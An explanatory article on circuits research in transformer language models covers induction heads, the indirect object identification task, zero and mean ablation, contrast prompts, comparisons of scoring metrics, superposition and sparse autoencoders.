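# Circuits research on transformer language models: what it tries to show, how it is done, and how zero ablation differs from mean ablation

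## What circuits research tries to establish

Circuits research studies how a trained neural network produces a particular behaviour. A researcher picks something the network does, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and tries to find which internal parts produce that output and what they compute. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to explain neural networks through their internal computations. It is needed because engineers don't write those computations themselves. They write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts its training data well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

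Most circuits research is now on transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The research is practical because a transformer's parts add their outputs together, and because a researcher with access to the model can read or overwrite any number inside it while it runs.

### How a transformer computes

A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for a language model, takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The vocabulary is fixed, at roughly 50,000 tokens in the small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. "Decoder-only" means here that the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones.

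The computation begins with a lookup. An embedding matrix, W_E, supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, several hundred numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the opening entry in the residual stream, the running sum that the model keeps at each token position. Then comes a stack of blocks, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each layer takes the current sum as its input and adds its own output to it. If one leaves aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation, the stream at the top of the model is simply

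final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention layers + outputs of all MLP layers.

An unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The residual stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it, so a component in the third block can pass a vector directly to a component in the fortieth. In this field, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can study or remove separately. Its activation is the number or vector it computes for a particular input, so activations, unlike weights, change from one input to the next.

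A transformer with no blocks could only embed a token and unembed it again. At best, it could learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything beyond these pairwise statistics requires information from other positions, which only the attention layers can move.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. In the standard description, the layer concatenates the heads' results and multiplies the combined vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to cutting the matrix into one slice per head, multiplying each head's result by its own slice, and adding each product to the residual stream. The heads of a layer therefore contribute independently. A researcher can subtract one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer, although every later layer will then receive a changed input.

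An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues had little success in understanding MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work. Because of the nonlinear function, an analyst cannot simply multiply the weight matrices together, and few of the neurons had a meaning they could guess.

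### Where to look and what to copy

Attention heads gave way more easily, because their arithmetic comes apart into two pieces. Write the residual stream as a matrix x with one row per token, the convention that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) follow in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. One head then adds to the stream

A x W_V W_O

and the expression is easiest to read from x outwards. W_V shrinks each token's row to a short "value" vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long. A, the attention pattern, is a square table of weights with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position. The weights in a row are never negative, they sum to one, and those for later positions are zero. Multiplying by A thus gives each position a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and before it. W_O stretches the average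 back to the width of the stream. (Elhage and colleagues treat each token's vector as a column, so their version reads A ⊗ W_O W_V. The operation is the same.)

The attention pattern has a formula of its own:

A = softmax( x W_Q W_Kᵀ xᵀ / √d )

where d is the length of the head's short vectors. The product x W_Q gives every position a query and x W_K gives every position a key. The dot product of a query and a key is a score for that pair of positions, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights.

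The four matrices of a head act only in two pairs. The query-key pair, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines which positions the head attends to. The output-value pair, W_V W_O, determines what the head copies from those positions and how the copy changes the residual stream. In the product A x W_V W_O, the attention pattern A multiplies x on the left and mixes positions, while W_V W_O multiplies x on the right and applies the same transformation at every position.

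Both pairs take the same x as input, but Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that they can be studied separately. They imagine running the model once to record every head's attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model without MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the patterns. Once the attention weight on a source token is fixed, that token's effect on the output depends only on the source token.

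Separating a head's query-key pair from its output-value pair also predicts mistakes that would look senseless from the model's outputs alone. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Its query-key pair can only make "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its output-value pair can only make "keep" promote "mind" and "bay", so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors when they read the weights of one-layer models.

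### From vision models to transformers

Researchers tried to extract readable procedures from neural networks before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues cite work from the 1990s that recast recurrent neural networks as finite-state automata, machines that move between a limited number of states. Current circuits research began with image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, set out the approach in *Zoom In*, an essay on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They compared their method to the microscope and proposed a kind of cell biology for neural networks.

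"Zoom In" makes three claims and labels them all speculative. The first is that networks contain features, which are directions in a layer's activations (often single neurons) that respond to a nameable property, such as a curve at a certain angle. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand. The third, supported only by anecdotal evidence, is that similar features and circuits form in different models. The essay notes that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, also made three claims in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

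Olah and colleagues' strongest example is a family of curve detectors. Laid out as a grid, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a curve of positive numbers, so the later neuron responds when the earlier neuron finds short pieces of curve along the right line. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. The team then set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. Another circuit detects cars by combining detectors for windows above and wheels below. The team stressed that such accounts are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

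Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended the programme to language models in 2021. They compared its aim to reverse engineering a compiled program, which is nearly unreadable, into source code that a person can follow. Reverse engineering models in this way might explain known safety problems and reveal unknown ones. The team called its work very preliminary and studied only toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Some researchers have since settled for more limited, practical aims.

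The move to transformers also changed what people mean by a circuit. Olah and colleagues used the term for a set of features and the weights between them. Rai and colleagues describe how later work widened it to cover the outputs of whole components, such as attention heads. The resulting general definition represents the model's computation as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the routes by which they pass information to one another as edges. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning some of these nodes and edges, that a researcher proposes is responsible for a stated behaviour.

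### The induction head

The first circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in a transformer with more than one layer has two nodes. It continues repeated sequences by promoting "B" after "A B … A", whatever A and B are. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into three pieces and the right continuation is "urs".

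Token positions run from 1 ("Mr") to 11 (the second "D"). At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer puts most of its attention weight on the position just before. It adds information about the token there to the residual stream at the current position. After the first layer, position 3 therefore holds information about its own token, "urs", and about the "D" before it.

In the second layer, the induction head at position 11 forms its query from the current token, "D". It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so each earlier position presents, in effect, the token that preceded it:

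| Position | Token | Trace of the preceding token | Matches the query "D"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | D | Mr | no |
| 3 | urs | D | yes |
| 4 | ley | urs | no |
| 10 | Mr | full stop | no |

The match at position 3 draws the induction head's attention weight there. The head's output-value pair copies the token at that position, "urs", and raises that token's logit.

This mechanism needs the previous-token head. If the second head compared "D" with the tokens themselves, it would match position 2 and copy "D". The trace shifts every key by one place, so the second head instead matches the position after the earlier "D" and copies the token there. A one-layer model cannot do this, because it has no earlier head to write the trace.

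Elhage and colleagues tested the account on a string of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words go together are useless. The heads still attended to the right places. The team also checked each head's weights to see whether the query-key product, taken through the previous-token head, favours identical tokens, and whether the output-value product raises the logit of the attended token. All the induction heads scored near the extreme on both measures. A later correction reported that a bug had hidden some connections and that two of the induction heads also read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head mechanism is the minimal version of what the model does.

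### Why outputs alone cannot settle the algorithm

Several mechanisms could lead a model to complete "Mr D" with "urs", and someone who saw only the input text and the prediction could not tell which one the model used. The model might have stored the name during training. It might contain a head of the simpler type common in one-layer models, which promotes any earlier token that could plausibly come next. Or it might contain the induction circuit.

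Better test inputs rule out some explanations of a model's behaviour. Random tokens, for example, rule out explanations based on stored names or plausibility, but more than one procedure could still produce the same results. Elhage and colleagues note that models with position codes in the residual stream have a second way to form an induction head, through arithmetic on the positions. The two constructions could agree on every test. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that models with identical input-output behaviour may run radically different computations. One may rely on something robust and another on a shortcut that fails when conditions change, and a user would want to know which before that happens.

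Looking inside a model helps, but it can also mislead. When an induction head finds no match for the current token, it attends mostly to the first token of the text, where the value vector is small, so the head moves almost no information. A person who inspected only the attention pattern would conclude that the first token mattered a great deal. The previous-token head's pattern makes that head look less important than it is, because it doesn't show that a head in the next layer depends on it.

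For this reason Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for research that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them, meaning that it overwrites an activation during a run and measures how the output changes. Intervening without first examining the internals reveals little, because a drop in the score shows that something broke but not what the broken part was computing. Without both, the evidence for a claim can be much weaker. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads might account for most of a transformer's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, where they had the weights and knockout experiments, but as medium-strength and correlational for large models.

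### Three claims of rising strength

A researcher who reports a circuit may mean that its components matter, that they suffice, or that they run a particular algorithm.

Researchers show that components matter to a behaviour by removing them and finding that this impairs the behaviour. This result is the easiest to get and to overinterpret. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that such an experiment cannot rule out other subgraphs with a similar effect, and that removing randomly chosen circuits sometimes impairs the behaviour as much as removing the circuit under study.

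To test whether components are sufficient for a behaviour, researchers keep them and overwrite everything else with activations that lack the relevant information. If the behaviour survives, the circuit can produce it alone. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph sufficient to produce the behaviour, whereas Barez and colleagues require only that the parts jointly contribute to it. Readers therefore have to check which definition a paper uses. Full sufficiency is rare; Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

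The claim about the algorithm covers what each part computes and how the steps combine, as in the account of the induction head above. It needs evidence of what the parts compute as well as where they are, and finding a circuit sufficient to reproduce the behaviour does not supply that evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every subgraph and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each of the 85, they listed every interpretation of the neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found 535.8 interpretations per subgraph on average, more than 45,000 in all.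 The count grew steeply with the size of the network, and no network they trained had exactly one interpretation.

XOR on two inputs has only four cases, too few to constrain a description much, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for a language model. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several functions at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four functions. The ambiguity persists in transformers, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that when the inputs vary in a controlled way, a discovery algorithm returns circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function.

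Part of the ambiguity is harmless, because coarser and finer descriptions of one circuit can all be correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates a circuit from its interpretation, which it defines as a simpler causal model whose output stays within a set error of the circuit's. Any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. "The head copies the token that followed last time" is compatible with a full account of the head's queries and keys. However, most of the readings that Méloux and colleagues counted are incompatible, because they assign different logic gates to the same neurons.

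### Knockouts and their relatives in biology

The standard intervention is ablation, or knockout, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation during a run so that it no longer carries its usual information. Both names come from the life sciences. Neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the deficit that follows damage to it, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents ablation in networks as the same kind of experiment. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) recounts how biologists have used such studies on systems ranging from the fruit fly's nervous system to the human brain. Geneticists similarly disable a gene and look for what goes wrong in the animal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) mentions a proposal to treat ablation as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability.

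Removing parts of a network to learn what they do raises some of the same problems as it does in biology. Brains and artificial networks both tend to get worse gradually under damage, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls graceful degradation, so a small deficit may be little help in working out what the lost part did. The same work stresses that single neurons often encode several concepts. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and removing it would disturb the processing of all three. Biologists also use the term degeneracy for structurally different elements that perform one function, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* draws a parallel with the interchangeable circuits of transformers. If one element can do the work of another, removing either may have no noticeable effect.

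In other respects, a network is a far better experimental subject than a brain. A brain lesion is permanent, and unobserved factors can distort the results of manipulating a brain. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that some manipulations now common in networks are often technically infeasible in brains. A researcher can run a transformer on the same text with and without one head, keep everything else identical, and undo the knockout immediately. An animal bred without a gene may adapt to its absence during development. A transformer's weights stay fixed during a knockout experiment, so only later components in the same run can compensate.

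Removing an attention head differs from destroying tissue or deleting a gene because the experimenter must choose what replaces the head's output. Destroyed tissue falls silent and a deleted gene makes no protein, but the residual stream is a sum, so some vector has to be added where the output would have gone. A vector of zeros, the apparent equivalent of silence, can remove more than the head's information about the current text. If the head's output normally stays close to some non-zero value, training has fitted the later layers to that value, and zeros remove it too.

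## Choosing a behaviour, its prompts and a score

Before removing a head, a researcher has to decide which behaviour to explain, which prompts to run and which number to record. These choices determine much of the answer. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that the comparison input "defines the task to a large extent", and they make the same point about the score.

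### A behaviour that suits the method

The behaviour should be narrow. A broad behaviour, such as writing good English, draws on most of the model, so almost any knockout would damage it and the damage would reveal little about the part removed.

The model must also perform the behaviour reliably. If it is guessing, there is no mechanism to find, and a knockout can't push a score below chance. Mueller and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" It ranked the right answer first among four options 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It does far better at choosing between two names in a sentence, which is one reason so much circuits research has used that task.

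Finally, the answer should fit in one token, because a single run of the model scores only the next token. Longer answers take several runs, each of which depends on the tokens before it. Even the answer to a simple sum can take several tokens, since two of the four models in MIB split numbers into digits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first token of longer answers, such as some country names, which works if the right and wrong answers start with different tokens.

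### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). It studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it occurs in ordinary language and a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

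The prompts come from 15 templates, with gaps filled from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Each template comes in two name orders. "Mary and John … John" has the order ABBA once the answer is added, and "John and Mary … John" has the order BABA. If every prompt were ABBA, a model could succeed by always copying the first name. Every word that fills a gap is one token long, so each position plays the same role in every prompt from a given template.

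Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference, meaning the logit of the correct name (such as "Mary") minus that of the wrong name, was 3.56. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. The probability can be this low because English allows many continuations that are neither name, such as "the cashier".

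### Contrast prompts

A contrast prompt keeps most of the original and changes only what the researcher wants to trace. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar is the same and a name should still come next, but no name repeats, so nothing in the prompt indicates which name is correct. For their knockouts, they replaced activations with averages over such prompts. Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have removed too little, because a name repeats in every one of them and the averages would preserve that information.

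Small differences in the contrast can change which components an experiment finds. Mueller and colleagues also use a contrast labelled "ABC", but theirs changes only the third name. In a prompt that introduces Nick and John, for example, "Nick offered a nail to" becomes "Bob offered a nail to". Later words cannot affect earlier positions, so every activation before "Bob" is the same as in the original prompt. Exchanging those activations has no effect, so the experiment can only find components that act from the third name onwards.

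Other contrasts isolate parts of the task. Wang and colleagues used several to study four middle-layer heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. They ran the model on the original prompt, but overwrote these heads' activations with the ones they had on a contrast prompt:

| Prompt that supplied the four heads' activations | Change from the original | Logit difference, Mary − John |
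|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave a drink to | none | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave a drink to | new names in the same pattern | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave a drink to | first two names swapped | −0.99 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave a drink to | the other name repeats | −3.16 |

Using new names reduced the logit difference by less than a third. Swapping the first two names reduced it far more, and the model now ranked "John" above "Mary", even though "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts. The heads therefore mostly carry information about where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser degree about which name it was. Making the other name repeat changes both, so that comparison alone would have shown that the heads matter, but not what information they carry.

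The choice can also determine which heads a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as writing the answer into the output. They detected only one when they changed the second "John" to "Mary", but nearly every version of their method detected all three when they replaced the first two names with random ones.

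The same reasoning applies outside IOI. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation identifies those that represent the language. Each comparison misses components that behave identically on both prompts, even if the model needs them. They advise using narrow contrasts to explore a model, and contrasts that vary everything in the hypothesis to test a finished circuit.

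### Five scores

The commonest scores for a run on the Mary and John prompt are these:

- **Logit difference** is logit(Mary) − logit(John). It equals log[P(Mary)/P(John)], because softmax divides both names by the same total.
- **Probability** is P(Mary).
- **Loss** is −log P(Mary), the quantity that training reduces.
- **Accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the right answer comes first, either in the whole vocabulary or among listed options.
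- **KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the full output before and after a knockout. If P is the original distribution and Q the new one, it is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) log[P(t)/Q(t)]. It is zero only if the two are identical.

The two versions of accuracy can differ widely. On MIB's version of IOI, Llama-3.1 8B produced the right name on 69% of prompts when it could output any token, but ranked the right name above the other name on nearly every prompt.

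A hypothetical prompt shows how the scores diverge. On this prompt, GPT-2 small exactly matches its averages, with a logit difference of 3.56 and a 49% probability for "Mary". "John" then has 1.4%, and other tokens share the rest. One knockout removes a head that promotes names in general, which lowers the logits of both names by 2. A different knockout instead removes a head that suppresses "John", which raises the logit of "John" by 2. Neither knockout changes any other logit.

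| Score | Intact model | Both names lose 2 | "John" gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.56 | 3.56 | 1.56 |
| P(Mary) | 49% | 12% | 45% |
| Loss | 0.71 | 2.14 | 0.80 |
| Is "Mary" ahead of "John"? | yes | yes | yes |
| KL divergence from intact model | 0 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Measured by probability, removing the head that promotes names in general has a large effect, and removing the head that suppresses "John" has almost none. The reverse is true for logit difference. Accuracy between the two names doesn't change in either case. Logit difference is a useful score for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but the wrong one for studying why it outputs a name at all, because it cancels any increase shared by both names.

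Logit difference also suits the additive structure of a transformer. If we ignore layer normalisation, each component's output contributes a fixed amount to the difference between two logits, whatever the other components contribute. Contributions to probability don't add up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same 2 extra logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

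Their preferred score, the logit difference, also has a weakness. It can grow because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. If the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, as it often does on a contrast prompt, an intervention that merely breaks the model will flatten its output and *raise* the logit difference. They therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

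### What Zhang and Nanda found, and what came after

By 2023, researchers were using different scores and had little agreement on which was best. Zhang and Nanda ran the same experiments with several of these scores. In the two experiments below, they ran the model on a contrast prompt, restored selected activations from the original prompt, and measured how far the original answer recovered.

In one experiment, they tested where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, processes the subject of a factual prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time, at different positions within the subject. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The claim that the model recalls facts at the last subject token therefore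 looks much stronger when the score is probability.

The IOI experiment exposed a more basic problem with scoring by probability, which cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right name's logit, so restoring either one should reduce the score. But on the contrast prompts, the original answer's probability averaged only 0.03, which left almost no room to fall. Restoring one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold, so the method missed that head. With three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005 and the method missed both heads. Logit difference can fall below zero, and using it revealed both heads in each case. Zhang and Nanda recommended it for this reason, and because it cancels the effect of heads that promote every name.

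Their tests only covered models of up to 6 billion parameters, but researchers still follow the recommendation. Mueller and colleagues adopted logit difference for MIB because of it, while conceding that no score is perfect. *Beyond Patching*, from November 2026, uses the gap between the logit difference on the original prompt and that on the contrast prompt. Other recent work reports several scores. *IBCircuit* (2026) gives logit difference and KL divergence for IOI, and adds a probability score for a task about comparing numbers. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) subtract the total probability of the wrong tokens from that of the right ones when many tokens are correct, as when any singular verb will do.

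KL divergence suits a researcher who wants a circuit to reproduce everything the model does on a prompt. It penalises any change, helpful or harmful, but it also measures variation unrelated to the task. Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has since traced such problems to rounding. When two distributions are close, as they usually are after removing one minor connection, the standard formulas subtract nearly equal numbers. The resulting errors affected 19–59% of the scores for connections in GPT-2 circuits, and almost vanished when the researchers used more stable formulas.

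### Common mistakes

A good average score can hide prompts on which the model fails. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two names and John's gift. GPT-2 small then wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. The rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, so the added length did not cause the failures. The logit difference is negative on failed prompts, so damaging the model can move it up towards zero and look like an improvement.

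Prompts that the model barely gets right also cause problems if the score is a fraction of the model's original performance. Wu and colleagues found that most of the most extreme results for single prompts came from dividing by a number close to zero, not from a fault in the circuit.

Saturation is the opposite problem. If "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens, a knockout that cuts the logit difference from 10 to 6 lowers the probability of "Mary" only from 99.995% to 99.75%. The same 4-logit drop from a starting difference of 2 lowers it from 88% to 12%. A researcher who ranks heads by their effect on probability on very easy prompts may therefore discard some that contribute a lot to the logit difference.

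Averages can also hide differences between groups of prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit and measured how much of the full model's logit difference it recovered. It consistently recovered more on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, and results for single prompts varied enormously around a respectable mean. The score also depended on whether they averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3, averaging first gives a recovery of 80%, while dividing first gives 188%.

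Circuits may differ more between templates than between name orders. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 small to choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, and the groups shared almost no connections. IOI circuits also varied by template. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single complete circuit for a task may not exist, and that averaging over templates can mislead.

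Circuits with different connections can still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed this with interchangeable circuits, although it varied how common the words were, not the templates. Wu and colleagues report one case where the difference mattered. They took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt, intervened on it in another, and made singular verbs more likely. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it is reason enough to report results separately for each template and name order.

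## Examining individual activations: heads, neurons and learned features

Once a researcher has chosen prompts and a score, they can knock out each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn and note which removals lower the logit difference. This shows which heads matter for IOI, but not what they do. Researchers examine activations to form a hypothesis specific enough for a knockout to refute. For example, the hypothesis that head 9 of layer 9 attends to the name that appears once and copies it to the output predicts that removing the head will lower the logit of "Mary" much more than that of "John". It also predicts that the head would copy any other name it attended to.

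### Attention patterns and logit projections

A head's attention pattern is the easiest thing to look at. On an IOI prompt, the row that matters is the one for the final "to", because the model predicts the next token from that position.

Wang and colleagues measured attention in the three late-layer heads that write the answer into the output. From the final position, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. The team guessed that the heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and called them name movers.

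An attention pattern can support only the first half of that guess. For the second half, researchers project the head's output onto the logits. The unembedding matrix W_U holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. If we ignore the last layer normalisation, a head's direct share of a token's logit is the dot product of the head's output with that token's vector:

direct contribution of head h to the logit of "Mary" = h · W_U[Mary]

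Subtracting h · W_U[John] gives the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. Wang and colleagues computed these projections for 500 samples and compared them with the attention weights. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. Their dot products omit layer normalisation, so they aren't in true logit units, but approximations that included it gave similar correlations.

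A head could produce this correlation on IOI prompts without copying names in general. To test for copying directly, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a name. They took the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrices, and unembedded the result. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which that name ranked among the top five tokens in the vocabulary. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored under 20%.

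The two heads that lower the right name's logit attend to names just as the three name movers do, so attention patterns alone would not have separated the two groups. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the two heads' output-value matrices, the copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. The team called them negative name movers and speculated that they limit the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

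### Scoring heads on random tokens

Computing the copy score requires guessing what a head copies. Olsson and colleagues wanted a test for induction heads that would work on any head in any model, including large models with MLP layers, whose weights are hard to analyse. They therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens.

Two scores measure this behaviour. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its match in the first. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The scores form a continuum, though Olsson and colleagues found a clear subset of heads that scored far above chance.

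These scores make it quick to search a model for heads of a familiar type, but they don't show what a head contributes to other tasks. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads contribute to the IOI task, which has no repeated sequence to continue. At the second "John", the heads' output indicates that the name has appeared before, and where. Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads in large models also match tokens that are only similar, such as a word and its translation. If so, the score on random tokens measures only their simplest behavior.

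### What the readings miss

A large attention weight does not show that the model uses the information the head moved. The value vector at the attended position may be tiny, as it is when an induction head has no match. Even if the vector is large, later components may not use it.

Logit projections have a different limitation because they measure only a component's direct effect on the output. For example, a previous-token head's projection onto the logits can be close to meaningless even though the induction circuit fails without that head.

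The projections can also be hard to interpret when they do measure something relevant. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Anthropic note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, breaks down a one-layer transformer's prediction of the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The direct path from the current token most strongly promotes " Mrs", the attention path "ely", and the MLP path "ATION". The model predicts "E" because only that continuation gets a fairly high score from all three paths. A researcher who projected each path separately and looked only at the top token would not have guessed "E".

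An MLP neuron has one activation per token position, so researchers usually interpret it by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages where the activation is highest, and looking for a common theme. Language models now do much of this labelling. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relied on descriptions written by a model, which proposed 20 candidates for each neuron. A second model then tried to predict the neuron's real activations from each candidate, and the candidate that gave the best predictions was kept.

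Top examples can mislead because they depend on the text that the researcher searched. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the explanation of a neuron changes with the dataset. Suppose a neuron's strongest activations all fall on the names of rivers in an encyclopedia, but on scenes of departure in a collection of novels. A researcher who searched only one of the two would have no reason to doubt the pattern they found. Top examples also leave out a neuron's moderate activations, which are far more common.

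Automated descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same output in both settings but looks incoherent when judged by its inputs, and its automated description doesn't mention "John".

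### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars appeared to do. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to one clean feature. Most of the field adopted superposition as the explanation, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction across many neurons and letting these directions overlap.

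A toy case shows how this can work. Take two neurons and three features, and let the features' directions lie 120° apart in the plane of the two activations. To read a feature back out, take the dot product of the activations with its direction:

| Active features | Reading for feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

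A nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes all the interference in the first row. In the second row, both active features appear at half strength, and in the third row the features cancel. Packing three features into two neurons therefore works well if they are rarely active together, which is plausible for features such as "this is Hebrew" and "this is a DNA sequence".

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however. Suppose two neurons carry only two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions are perpendicular. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways to get polysemanticity without superposition. Here, rotating the axes gives each feature its own axis, which is impossible with superposition because there are more features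 than axes.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions and outnumber the neurons, one response is to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = g( W_enc (x − b₁) + b₂ )

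x̂ = W_dec f + b₃

The function g, together with the training objective, keeps nearly all the entries of f at zero. One common version of g keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The rebuilt vector x̂ is a weighted sum of a few columns of W_dec plus a constant, and each column is the direction of one learned feature. A researcher can look up the passages that activate a feature, as with a neuron, and can remove the feature by subtracting its column, multiplied by its activation, from x.

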